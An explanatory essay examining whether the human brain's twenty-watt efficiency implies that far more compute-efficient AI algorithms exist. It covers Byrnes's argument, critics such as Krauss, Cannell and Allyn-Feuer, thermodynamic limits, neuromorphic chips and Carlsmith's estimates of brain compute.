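# Does the efficiency of the human brain show that far more compute-efficient AI algorithms exist?

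## What is the argument from brain efficiency?

The argument from brain efficiency is that the human brain's low power use and ability to learn from little data show that far better learning algorithms exist than the ones artificial intelligence (AI) companies use today. A human brain runs on about twenty watts, roughly the power of a light bulb, and a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the words used to train a modern AI system. Some researchers who make this argument add that whoever finds such an algorithm could run a great many capable agents on chips already in data centres. Others conclude from the same power figure that machines with human abilities are a long way off.

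The brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals, connected through junctions called synapses. When the signals arriving at a neuron add up past a threshold, it fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike (Riaz, 2026, *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*). An artificial neural network is a computer program loosely based on this design. Many simple units pass numbers to one another, and an adjustable number on each connection (a weight, or parameter) sets how strongly one unit affects the next.

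Training a network means adjusting its weights, example by example, to improve its outputs, and running it means using the trained network. Engineers usually train and run a network at separate times, whereas a brain learns and works at the same time throughout life. The best-known AI systems today are large language models (LLMs), which engineers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve tasks. "Compute" means the arithmetic needed to train and run a network. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step, and FLOP/s is the number of these steps per second.

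### The six premises

1. The brain achieves general intelligence with modest power, compute and data.
2. Current AI needs far more of at least one of these for comparable ability.
3. So better learning algorithms exist than the ones now in use.
4. Those algorithms can run on ordinary chips.
5. People or AI systems can find them.
6. Whoever does could run a very large population of capable agents at once.

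Most of the dispute concerns premise 3, which uses the brain as an existence proof, meaning that it shows something is possible without showing how to build it. But the brain shows only that this efficiency is possible for a learning algorithm combined with living cells, whatever evolution built in beforehand, and some twenty years of upbringing by other people. Premise 3 attributes the efficiency to the algorithm. If the efficiency comes from one of the other factors, premise 3 can be false even though premises 1 and 2 are true.

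Premise 4 depends on separating an algorithm from the tissue that carries it out. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose essays set out much of the argument, makes this distinction in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do.) By "brain-inspired" he means AI that copies the brain's high-level algorithms and leaves out details such as spikes. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021) gives the example of thirty neurons wired so that a wave of activity travels round a loop for ever. A computer could simulate all thirty neurons and their connections, or it could compute a sine wave with one line of code. The example is favourable to the argument because we already know what the circuit does. Nobody knows what most of the brain's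 circuits compute, so we can only guess how much a programmer could leave out.

Premise 6 is a matter of division:

number of agents = installed compute (FLOP/s) ÷ compute to run one agent (FLOP/s)

A data centre with 100,000 accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, can run 10,000 agents if each agent needs ten chips. If a better algorithm lets ten agents share one chip, the same data centre can run a million. Forecasters use the term "compute overhang" for the stock of chips that already exists when such an algorithm arrives.

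### Four kinds of efficiency

"Efficiency" can refer to at least four quantities, each of which matters to a different part of the conclusion, but popular versions of the argument treat it as one.

| Kind | What it measures | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Joules for a piece of work, or watts while working | The electricity bill |
| Running compute | FLOP/s to operate a trained system | How many agents a stock of chips can run |
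| Training compute | Total FLOP to make a system learn | Who can afford to build one |
| Data | Words, hours or trials needed to reach a given skill | Whether a machine can learn where examples are scarce |

The most common mistake is to confuse energy with power. Hoogland (2022), in *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers*, objects that people compare the energy used to train a large model with the power of a waking brain, although the two are measured in different units. The opening of *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) compares megawatt-hours of training with the brain's twenty watts, though the paper goes on to require explicit boundaries for any such comparison. A brain running at twenty watts for thirty years uses about five megawatt-hours. That is still a small amount for a whole upbringing, but it is an amount of energy, so it can be compared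 with the energy used in a training run.

The same algorithm can also use different amounts of energy on different hardware. In his 2021 essay, Byrnes took a middling estimate of the brain's computation and calculated that chips of the time would draw about 200 kilowatts to perform it, ten thousand times what the brain uses. Because the computation is the same in both cases, a large gap in power use cannot by itself show a gap in algorithms.

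Data efficiency is also different from compute efficiency. By the age of twelve a child has heard perhaps a hundred million words, while a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given date) trains on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is more than a hundred thousand times as many. But a learner can often make up for having less data by using more compute on the data it has. According to *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), a model trained four times on the same text does almost as well as one trained once on four times as much text. The first model uses a quarter of the data but the same amount of compute. Even closing the data gap completely might therefore leave training compute the same or higher, which would not support premise 6.

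Finally, Byrnes (2023) noticed in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about ten million times lower when he estimates it from brains than when he extrapolates from language models. He had no good explanation for the difference.

### Who makes the argument

Byrnes (2025) gives the fullest recent statement of the argument in *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that LLMs lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and cites the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as proof that such a core exists. He thinks the whole cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across about a hundred million similar units, that starts from random settings and learns everything else.

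Byrnes has a second argument for readers who reject that picture of the cortex. The design of the entire brain has to fit in the genome, which is small, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with that same brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which had any obvious bearing on life on the savannah. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of what the layers of the cortex do. None has yielded a simulation with much practical use, and Byrnes takes this as a sign that nobody has found the real algorithm yet.

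The fallback claim is easier to defend, but it establishes less. A design that fits in a genome has a short description, and a short program can still take an enormous amount of computation to run. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* grants that the code for AGI may fit in a few hundred lines, yet it estimates that training would take at least a thousand times the compute that the best consumer chip can provide.

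By contrast, Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run an AGI at human level and human speed, and could even train one from scratch. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute used for the largest LLMs in 2022. Using his cited figure of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, that would be about 2 × 10²² FLOP. If he is right, the world already has enough chips for hundreds of millions of such agents. He does not defend these numbers in the 2025 essay and refers readers to his 2023 essay, where he gave 75% odds that one gaming PC could run an AGI and said much less about training it.

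Byrnes believes that LLMs will never reach AGI, but the six premises of this version do not depend on that belief, because a more compute-efficient algorithm could exist even if LLMs also reach AGI. In a comment on the 2026 critique, he explained that his low estimate comes mainly from judging how much computation the brain performs, and less from its data efficiency, which the child's hundred million words illustrate.

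Others start from data. On the forum LessWrong in 2021 a user named lsusr, prompted partly by Byrnes's essay of that year, published *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, a prediction in five numbered claims:

- Neural networks of the current kind use data so badly that no amount of scaling will let them beat people at everything.
- The brain has a radically different core algorithm, which gains much more from extra data.
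- A handful of scientific papers could describe that algorithm, at about the length and difficulty of Einstein's papers of 1905.
- Once the mathematics is public, it will run at scale on silicon within ten years.
- Within ten more, a start-up will be able to afford a system beyond the smartest person alive.

Readers pointed out that the title had the term backwards, since it is hardware that lies idle, and lsusr agreed. When someone asked how sure the claims were, lsusr answered "at least 10%". One commenter believed premise 3 but rejected premise 4. They gave 60% to the radically different algorithm and 75% to the handful of papers, but well under 5% to the algorithm running at scale within a decade, because they thought computers still fell far short of the brain's wiring.

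Investors have since funded work on the data version of the argument. Albert Gu, an AI researcher, wrote in *More learning, less data* that the field had long known about the gap in data but ignored it because scaling worked so well. In February 2026, Bellan, Korosec and colleagues reported in *This Sequoia-backed lab thinks the brain is 'the floor, not the ceiling'* that a new laboratory, Flapping Airplanes, had raised $180 million in seed funding to make models learn from far less data. The slogan in the title goes further than premise 3 because it treats the brain as the minimum a good algorithm should achieve.

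### Where critics doubt it

Several objections challenge the inference from the brain's efficiency to better algorithms. The brain may owe its low power use to its hardware. Riaz points out that a synapse both stores and processes information, so the brain avoids constantly moving data between memory and processor, which uses so much of a chip's energy. The brain may also perform more computation than Byrnes allows, which would leave less room for algorithms to improve. Evolution may have done much of the learning in advance, and Hoogland, who counts evolution as the brain's training run, finds biology less efficient than AI by at least fifteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten). *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* argues that childhood also provides prior learning, since a teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent nearly two decades seeing, moving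 and listening.

Other critics could accept that a much better algorithm is possible and still doubt the predicted consequences. They could argue that someone should have found it by now, and Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of such commercial value are rare. The algorithm may also depend on many finely tuned details that programmers would struggle to reproduce, though Byrnes thinks a small team could manage with some trial and error. Ryan Greenblatt, in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, expects weak and costly versions to run on large clusters more than a year before any version runs on a gaming card, so the later version would be much less surprising. Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the brain is already within about a factor of ten of the physical limits on energy for its size, so a machine that matched it would have little room for further gains.

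### The same twenty watts as a reason for doubt

The brain's efficiency has also been used to argue that human-level AI is far off. In *What, Me Worry?*, the physicist Lawrence Krauss (2015) estimated that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than ten terawatts, while the brain uses ten watts (estimates of the brain's power use vary by about a factor of two). The ratio is a trillion, or about forty doublings. Krauss assumed that chip efficiency doubles every three years and calculated that closing the gap would take 120 years.

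Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, disputed this argument. The energy efficiency of computers had been doubling every 1.57 years, which alone cuts the wait to about 63 years. Ten terawatts also implies more computation than most estimates attribute to the brain. On Krauss's figures, a hundred-watt graphics chip could run only a hundred-billionth of a mind, yet such chips could already transcribe speech tolerably well. Operators now typically serve a frontier LLM from a machine with about eight accelerators, which together draw several kilowatts, around a billionth of what Krauss required. LLMs lack some human abilities, but it is hard to believe that those abilities account for a billionfold difference in power.

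Sandberg's deeper objection is that the brain's energy use proves only that a system that efficient can exist. Other designs might do the same mental work with far less energy. Krauss and Byrnes draw opposite forecasts from the same figure for the brain because Krauss held the amount of computation fixed and let only the chips improve, while Byrnes expects the computation to shrink on the same chips.

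Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), agree that if AGI arrives by 2043 at the cost of human labour, it will almost certainly be because someone made it run on much less compute than a brain uses. But they doubt this will happen in time. They argue that evolution has selected strongly for efficiency in the brain, and that engineers seldom find it easy to match systems that evolved over a long time. They estimate that even an AGI that needed a thousandth of the brain's compute would have to wait until chips were a hundred times cheaper to make and power.

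How much an AI's power use matters depends on what its work is worth. In reply to Hoogland's essay, Byrnes asked why anyone should care if a brain-like algorithm on chips used ten thousand times as much power as a brain, since the electricity would still cost less than his local minimum wage. That much power is 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity would have to be somewhat cheaper for his comparison to hold in most places, but $20 an hour would not keep anyone from running an AI that could do an engineer's job.

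## Do twenty watts point to better algorithms or to better hardware?

The power a machine uses depends on how much computing it does and on how much computing it gets from each joule:

power (watts) = operations per second ÷ operations per joule

The algorithm mostly determines how many operations a task takes, and the hardware mostly determines how many operations can be done per joule. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a middling estimate, then on twenty watts it gets 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, which is better than any chip on sale. If it performs only 10¹³ FLOP/s on the same twenty watts, it gets a hundredth of that, which is worse than current chips, and its low energy use must come from the algorithm.

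Byrnes made a similar point in the discussion under Hoogland's essay. He saw no reason for anyone to change their mind about how many theoretical breakthroughs AGI still needs if Intel announced carbon-nanotube chips that did ten times as much work per joule.

### A brain's worth of computing on current chips

NVIDIA rates its Rubin accelerator at 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers and 4 × 10¹⁵ for the more precise 16-bit kind. A 100-megawatt data centre holds 40,000 of them, so each one accounts for 2,500 watts, including its share of everything else on the site. For brain compute of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s:

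- at 8 bits, 2,500 W × (1 ÷ 17.5) ≈ 143 W
- at 16 bits, 2,500 W × (1 ÷ 4) = 625 W

That is seven to thirty-one times what the brain uses. These figures assume the hardware runs at its peak rated speed, and a program that reached only a third of that speed would need about three times the power. The table uses the price American industrial customers paid for electricity in August 2026, which was 9.64 cents per kilowatt-hour according to the EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). Commercial customers paid 14.47 cents.

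| Assumed brain compute (FLOP/s) | Power at 8 bits | Power at 16 bits | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 14 W | 63 W | 0.1 to 0.6 cents |
| 10¹⁵ | 143 W | 625 W | 1.4 to 6 cents |
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 kW | 6.3 kW | 14 to 60 cents |
| 10¹⁷ | 14 kW | 63 kW | $1.40 to $6 |

In the top row, 8-bit arithmetic uses less power than the brain does, so if that estimate of brain compute is right, there is no energy gap to explain.

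Byrnes compared the cost of running 200 kilowatts with his local minimum wage. That much power would now cost $19 an hour at the industrial price and $29 at the commercial one, well above the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. His conclusion still holds, because matching the brain's computing on current chips takes far less power.

Byrnes's estimate was probably too high even when he made it. A reader of his 2021 essay objected that it was off by a factor of a thousand, since an Nvidia A100 could perform more than 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second on 250 watts. They disagreed mostly about the efficiency of chips. Byrnes had taken five billion FLOP per joule from a list of supercomputers, while the reader took about five trillion from the A100's specifications. Byrnes guessed that a graphics chip is so efficient because it multiplies large blocks of numbers in parallel, whereas the supercomputer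 figure covered arithmetic on arbitrary numbers fetched from memory. He agreed that the graphics chip was the better guide and added a note to his essay.

They also differed over how much computation the brain does. Both thought that about 10¹⁴ spikes reach synapses each second. Byrnes followed the researcher Joe Carlsmith, whose central estimate works out to about ten FLOP per arriving spike, while the reader assumed one. Using the reader's figure would cut the power by another factor of ten, to about 25 watts. When pressed for his own number, Byrnes said he would go below one FLOP.

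All these figures assume that the data a chip needs is already in its processor, which would not be true for a brain-sized network. Cannell, in *Brain Efficiency*, estimates that the brain's synapses store about 10¹⁵ bits. Moving that much data three centimetres, from a graphics chip's memory to its processor, takes about 3,000 joules. A single brain-sized network that did this a hundred times a second would draw 300 kilowatts for data movement alone. Engineers avoid most of this energy use by running many copies of a network together, so that each weight they fetch serves all the copies. Cannell thinks this would reduce the power to about a kilowatt per copy.

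### Where the brain's energy goes

The brain uses a good deal of energy on communication between its cells. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites as evidence the brain's high energy use and its large volume of white matter, the tissue that holds the long fibres between distant neurons. Communication is hard to separate from computation, though, because a synapse both passes on a signal and sets how strongly it affects the next neuron. Learning also takes a lot of energy. According to Jamadar (2025), the brain accounts for up to half of the body's basic energy needs in early childhood, while it remodels its synapses and supporting cells.

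Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025) reports that Jamadar's group found a brain working on a demanding task uses only 5% more energy than a resting one. For a brain that uses twenty watts, that is one extra watt, so nearly all the power goes to keeping the brain ready to work.

Chips use far more energy to move numbers than to combine them. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives figures of about 20 femtojoules to add two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules to fetch them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much. The brain doesn't use energy on this kind of fetch because its synapses also serve as its memory. This is a hardware advantage, and no change of algorithm would give it to a chip whose memory is separate from its processor.

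### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for some steps of a computation. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure. At that minimum, twenty watts would be enough for nearly 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is almost seven million erasures per operation.

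Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, and that builders can therefore do much better. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers means erasing at most sixteen bits, so at that limit 10¹⁵ such multiplications a second need only about 50 millionths of a watt, and the brain's twenty watts is 400,000 times that.

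Cannell thinks this minimum is the wrong benchmark because no working machine could run on it. Random thermal motion would keep flipping a switch that used only the Landauer energy, so it would give the wrong answer almost half the time. Reliable switching takes about fifty times as much energy. Synapses also multiply in analogue form, by varying a flow of charged particles, and the flow has to be large enough to stand out from its own noise. By Cannell's formula, b bits of precision need about 2²ᵇ particles. That is roughly 100,000 particles for 8 bits, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation, so 10¹⁵ operations a second would take one watt.

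Then he adds the wiring. The brain has about a billion metres of it, and Cannell estimates that a signal loses 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit for every nanometre it travels. At ten bits a second:

10 bits/s × 10¹⁸ nm × 10⁻¹⁹ J per bit per nm = 1 W

Wiring and synapses together come to about two watts. Cannell puts the brain's total use at ten watts, and he gets his factor of ten from these figures.

The LessWrong user DaemonicSigil disputed each of these energy requirements in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). A reliable switch must hold more energy than the minimum, but a suitable design can recover most of that energy when erasing the bit. Nothing in physics requires multiplication to be analogue, and a digital version has a minimum energy about 20,000 times lower. Moving a bit does not erase it, so wiring has no minimum energy use. For example, a hard drive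 drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Superconductors carry current without loss, and some already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which, like the brain, throw away the energy in each bit. Almost nobody is working on the alternative, reversible computing. He accepted that he should have said "limits for conventional computation" every time.

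Experts whom the funder Open Philanthropy consulted also disagreed. The physicist Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), he mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. David Wolpert reasoned that because the brain uses so much energy, evolution has presumably optimised it heavily. He added, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), that his fellow statistical physicists regard reversible computing as a non-starter. DaemonicSigil has the stronger argument about physics, but Cannell's narrower claim about what anyone is likely to build soon is harder to dismiss.

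### Why the limit says little about algorithms

Cannell's calculation estimates how little energy a machine could use to perform the brain's operations. It takes those operations as given, whereas a better algorithm would need fewer of them. Engineers can often delete much of an artificial neural network without changing what it does, and one commenter on the dispute expected that many of the brain's neurons could be removed too. If so, the brain might use close to the minimum energy for each operation while performing many operations it does not need.

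Byrnes added that brains cannot run some algorithms because neurons are slow. A brain has to recognise a face in a few dozen steps, so it must do much of the work in parallel, whereas a chip can run millions of steps in sequence in the same time. He compared the brain to a programmer who has only two clock cycles to compute a sine and must therefore store an enormous table of answers. With two hundred cycles, the programmer could calculate the value using almost no memory.

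Cannell also believes that the brain's algorithms are good. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, his 2023 restatement, argues that evolution arrived at similar circuits in several distant lineages, and that researchers looking for learning machines also ended up with neural networks. He concedes that this case is "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware. He also thinks that missing knowledge of the brain's algorithms holds AGI back more than any shortage of chips does, which puts him closer to Byrnes than the dispute over thermodynamics suggests.

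If Cannell is right about energy, better hardware would do little to improve a conventional machine that was already as energy-efficient as the brain. If DaemonicSigil is right, hardware could in principle improve enormously, using technology that does not yet exist. In either case, an algorithm that needed a hundredth of the operations would use about a hundredth of the electricity.

### Neuromorphic chips

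Some engineers have tried to copy the brain's hardware by building neuromorphic chips, which keep memory beside the circuits that use it. These chips are also event-driven, so a circuit does nothing until a signal reaches it. This saves the most energy when most units are silent at any moment. IBM's TrueNorth (2014) and Intel's first Loihi (2018) ran only networks that communicate in spikes. Newer designs such as SpiNNaker2 can also run ordinary networks.

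The energy savings can be large on small tasks. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) reports that a vision chip called Speck typically runs on 0.7 to 15 milliwatts. Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain's Emotion Waves* (2026) describes a spiking design that classifies emotions from electrical recordings of the scalp in 18 microseconds, using a fortieth of the energy that standard neural networks use.

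Language models are a harder test. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a small model with 370 million parameters to run on Loihi 2, Intel's second-generation neuromorphic chip. In preliminary results, it used about 0.4 joules per token generated. Conventional models of similar size used at least 0.7 joules per token on a small Nvidia chip for portable devices. The adapted model used about ten joules per token when run on an H100, a data-centre accelerator.

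The comparison with the H100 overstates Loihi's advantage, because the H100 was serving one request at a time and most of it sat idle. When reading a 16,000-token prompt, which a chip can process in parallel, the H100 used a quarter of Loihi's energy per token. *Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications* (2025) found the same effect on a small speech task, where grouping inputs into batches cut a graphics chip's energy per input by a factor of up to twenty. Data centres batch their users' requests whenever they can, so they have less to gain from neuromorphic hardware than hearing aids or drones do.

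Brain-inspired chips don't always use less energy than conventional ones. For a network that detects faults in metal 3D printing, *Neuromorphic computing for anomaly detection in a laser powder bed fusion process* (2025) estimated 0.6 microjoules per decision on a graphics chip, 0.82 on the brain-inspired chip Loihi and 22 on another, SpiNNaker2. The estimates come from published figures for energy per operation, so measurements on real devices might give a different ranking.

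None of this reduces the amount of data a machine needs to learn. Abreu and colleagues converted a model that others had already trained to run on Loihi. It scored almost exactly the same on six language tests after the conversion, but it had needed just as much text to reach that score. A brain-like learning rule might run efficiently on such a chip, but somebody would have to find the rule first.

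Premise 6 is about chips that data centres already own, the vast majority of which are ordinary accelerators. Riaz expects neuromorphic processors to work alongside graphics chips on specialised jobs, not to replace them. If the brain runs on twenty watts partly because its memory sits beside its processing and its circuits stay idle until a signal arrives, better software cannot bring that part of the saving to the installed chips.

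## How much computation does a human brain perform?

The power table above used assumed values of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for brain compute, the processing speed a computer would need to match what a human brain does. Other estimates spread much further. Nobody can measure brain compute directly, because neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic. To estimate it, researchers have to decide which physical processes in the brain matter for thinking, and then work out how much arithmetic would reproduce them.

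The usual starting point is Carlsmith's (2020) report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task a brain can do, given the right software. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out whether you have enough for a new one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 is enough, but a better design might use far fewer. His figures are therefore estimates of how much computation should be enough, and they don't show how much less a better algorithm could use.

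He considers four methods:

- The mechanistic method counts the signals that pass between brain cells and assigns some arithmetic to each.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can roughly do, and scales up to the whole.
- The limit method asks how many operations physics would allow on the brain's energy budget.
- The communication method infers computation from how fast the brain moves information around.

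### Adding up the synapses

Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method. It assumes that a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

The calculation starts with the number of spikes that arrive at synapses each second. Most estimates put the number of synapses between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. Many older calculations used an average firing rate of around 100 spikes a second, but Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, mainly because spikes take a lot of energy. According to one study he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes a second in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Electrode recordings tend to show higher rates, but electrodes may tend to pick up the most active cells.

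Carlsmith estimates that processing each arriving spike takes between 1 and 100 FLOP. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, the synapse's weight, which takes one addition. He guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough. The upper figure includes the response of the receiving neuron's channels, which open and close over about twenty milliseconds after a spike. One published estimate allows 40 FLOP for computing that response, and Carlsmith adds 60 more as a margin for complications.

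low: 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes/s × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s

high: 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike/s × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

A model also has to work out when each neuron fires. This can add substantially to the total, even though synapses outnumber neurons by a thousand or more to one, because a simulation may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second, whereas a synapse receives a spike once a second at most. For 10¹¹ neurons, a simple threshold rule applied every ten milliseconds takes 10¹³ FLOP/s. A compact model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many known firing patterns, takes about 10¹⁵. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the classic description of how a neuron's membrane produces a spike, take about 10¹⁷. Carlsmith thinks these equations include more detail than the brain's tasks require.

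Learning is one of the largest uncertainties in the estimate because nobody knows what rule the brain uses. A simple rule that adjusts a synapse according to the activity on either side of it takes perhaps three to five FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. Several of the experts favoured 1 to 100 FLOP per arriving spike for learning, so Carlsmith keeps his overall range at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

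Joe Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match a human brain, and he gives less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

The range would be too low if a model had to update every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike arrived. Updating 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses that often would take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. Some neurons also work with much finer timing than a millisecond. Neurons in the hearing system of owls respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds. If neurons fire ten times a second on average, the top of the range also rises tenfold.

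The estimate would be too high if the brain uses many neurons to do the work of one. In local networks of thousands of neurons, about ten variables can describe most of the activity, so a model might track those variables instead of individual cells. Carlsmith says that with more time he would have investigated this possibility first. He gives less weight to evidence that some people born without a cerebellum, which holds about 80% of the brain's neurons, have only mild intellectual impairments. The cerebellum uses a much smaller share of the brain's energy, and an estimate for all human tasks has to include those that need fine motor control, such as surgery and calligraphy.

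Overall, he finds the reasons for lower figures stronger than the reasons for higher ones. He also warns that it is easier to show that some amount of computation is enough than that it is necessary. He has little scientific evidence to check his estimates against. Biologists have had a wiring map of the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. A shortage of FLOP/s did not seem to be the main obstacle.

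### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

Instead of counting synapses, the functional method estimates how much computation a computer would need to do the job of one part of the nervous system, then scales that up to the whole brain. Carlsmith's shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), applies it first to the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye that begins visual processing. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's job with 10⁹ calculations a second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether the comparison uses mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up by those factors gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the brain.

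The retina anticipates movement and adjusts to different lighting, but Moravec assumed that it only detects edges and motion. Researchers have since trained deep neural networks to predict the spikes that leave the retina, and Carlsmith estimates very roughly that these networks would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina. The same scaling then gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith's estimate for the retina is at least ten thousand times higher than Moravec's. Moravec estimated the computation needed for the task he thought the retina performed, while the networks imitate the output of its cells, whether or not every detail of that output matters.

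For the visual cortex, Carlsmith starts from EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories using about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The network falls short of human vision in several ways, and in his middle case he assumes that closing the gap would take a hundred times as much computation. He also assumes that this kind of recognition occupies 1% of the visual cortex, which itself has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. Recognition then uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain:

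10¹⁰ FLOP/s × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

10¹⁰ FLOP/s × 100 ÷ 0.0001 = 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

His low and high cases widen the range, which now runs from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. He calls the two assumptions "very made-up" and treats the result as weak evidence that his mechanistic range isn't much too low.

The functional method can't show that the brain's algorithm is more efficient than ours, because it assumes that brain tissue is as efficient as an existing AI program. If someone found a vision algorithm that needed a hundredth of the computation, the method's estimate of brain compute would also fall by a factor of a hundred, even though the brain hadn't changed.

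### Energy and communication

The limit method divides the brain's power use of twenty watts by Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit. This gives a maximum of about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or about 10²¹ with 8-bit numbers. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher, but he doesn't consider this a strict ceiling, because the brain may not use operations that resemble FLOP.

He mentions two attempts at the communication method but hasn't checked either. AI Impacts, a research group, treated each arriving spike as one step along a connection in a network and estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ steps a second. Eight leading supercomputers could perform 500 to 600 FLOP for each such step, so a brain with the same ratio would perform about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, compared the brain with a single V100, an older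 Nvidia accelerator, and judged that the brain's capacity to move information was similar or worse, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. The two estimates differ by at least a factor of 100, so they do little to narrow the range.

### Simulating neurons or running their algorithm

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is more than enough. He first lowers the mechanistic estimate. He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a much better figure than 10¹⁵. He attributes the higher figure partly to rounding up several numbers at once and partly to treating every neuron like one of the cortex's large, heavily connected cells. He also prefers 0.1 spikes a second to 1, and one FLOP per arriving spike to 100. These changes bring the estimate down to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

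His larger point, which his sine-wave example also illustrates, is that even this sum gives the computation needed to simulate neurons, whereas a programmer who knew their algorithm could run it directly. For example, a laptop's processor can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. The laptop could also simulate a pocket calculator's chip, tracking thousands of transistors and wires as they interact, until the simulated calculator arrives at the product. The simulation gives the same answer but takes orders of magnitude more computation.

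Byrnes later gave the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer wrote an emulator, a program to imitate the console in every detail, and struggled to make it run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC. In the 1990s, 25-megahertz PCs had played the same games well with emulators that ignored details most players would never notice.

Carlsmith makes a similar comparison. A V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate that it performs 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

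Byrnes lowers his own figure for this reason by a factor of perhaps a hundred, though he says he isn't justifying that number. He also expects small savings from leaving out abilities such as smell. He therefore regards 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound. This is close to the 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s of an RTX 4090, the gaming card he had in mind when he gave 75% odds that one gaming PC could run an AGI.

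The examples support the general point better than they support any particular factor. The less faithful console emulators needed far less computation than a perfect imitation, but they still needed about eight times the console's clock speed. Computer chips are also unusually easy to summarise. The philosopher Rosa Cao told Carlsmith that digital computers become fast and reliable by making most of the physical detail inside them irrelevant, so that only whether a voltage is above or below some level matters. Nobody designed the brain that way. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that evolution works by adding complexity, and a brain may use physical details that an engineer would have suppressed.

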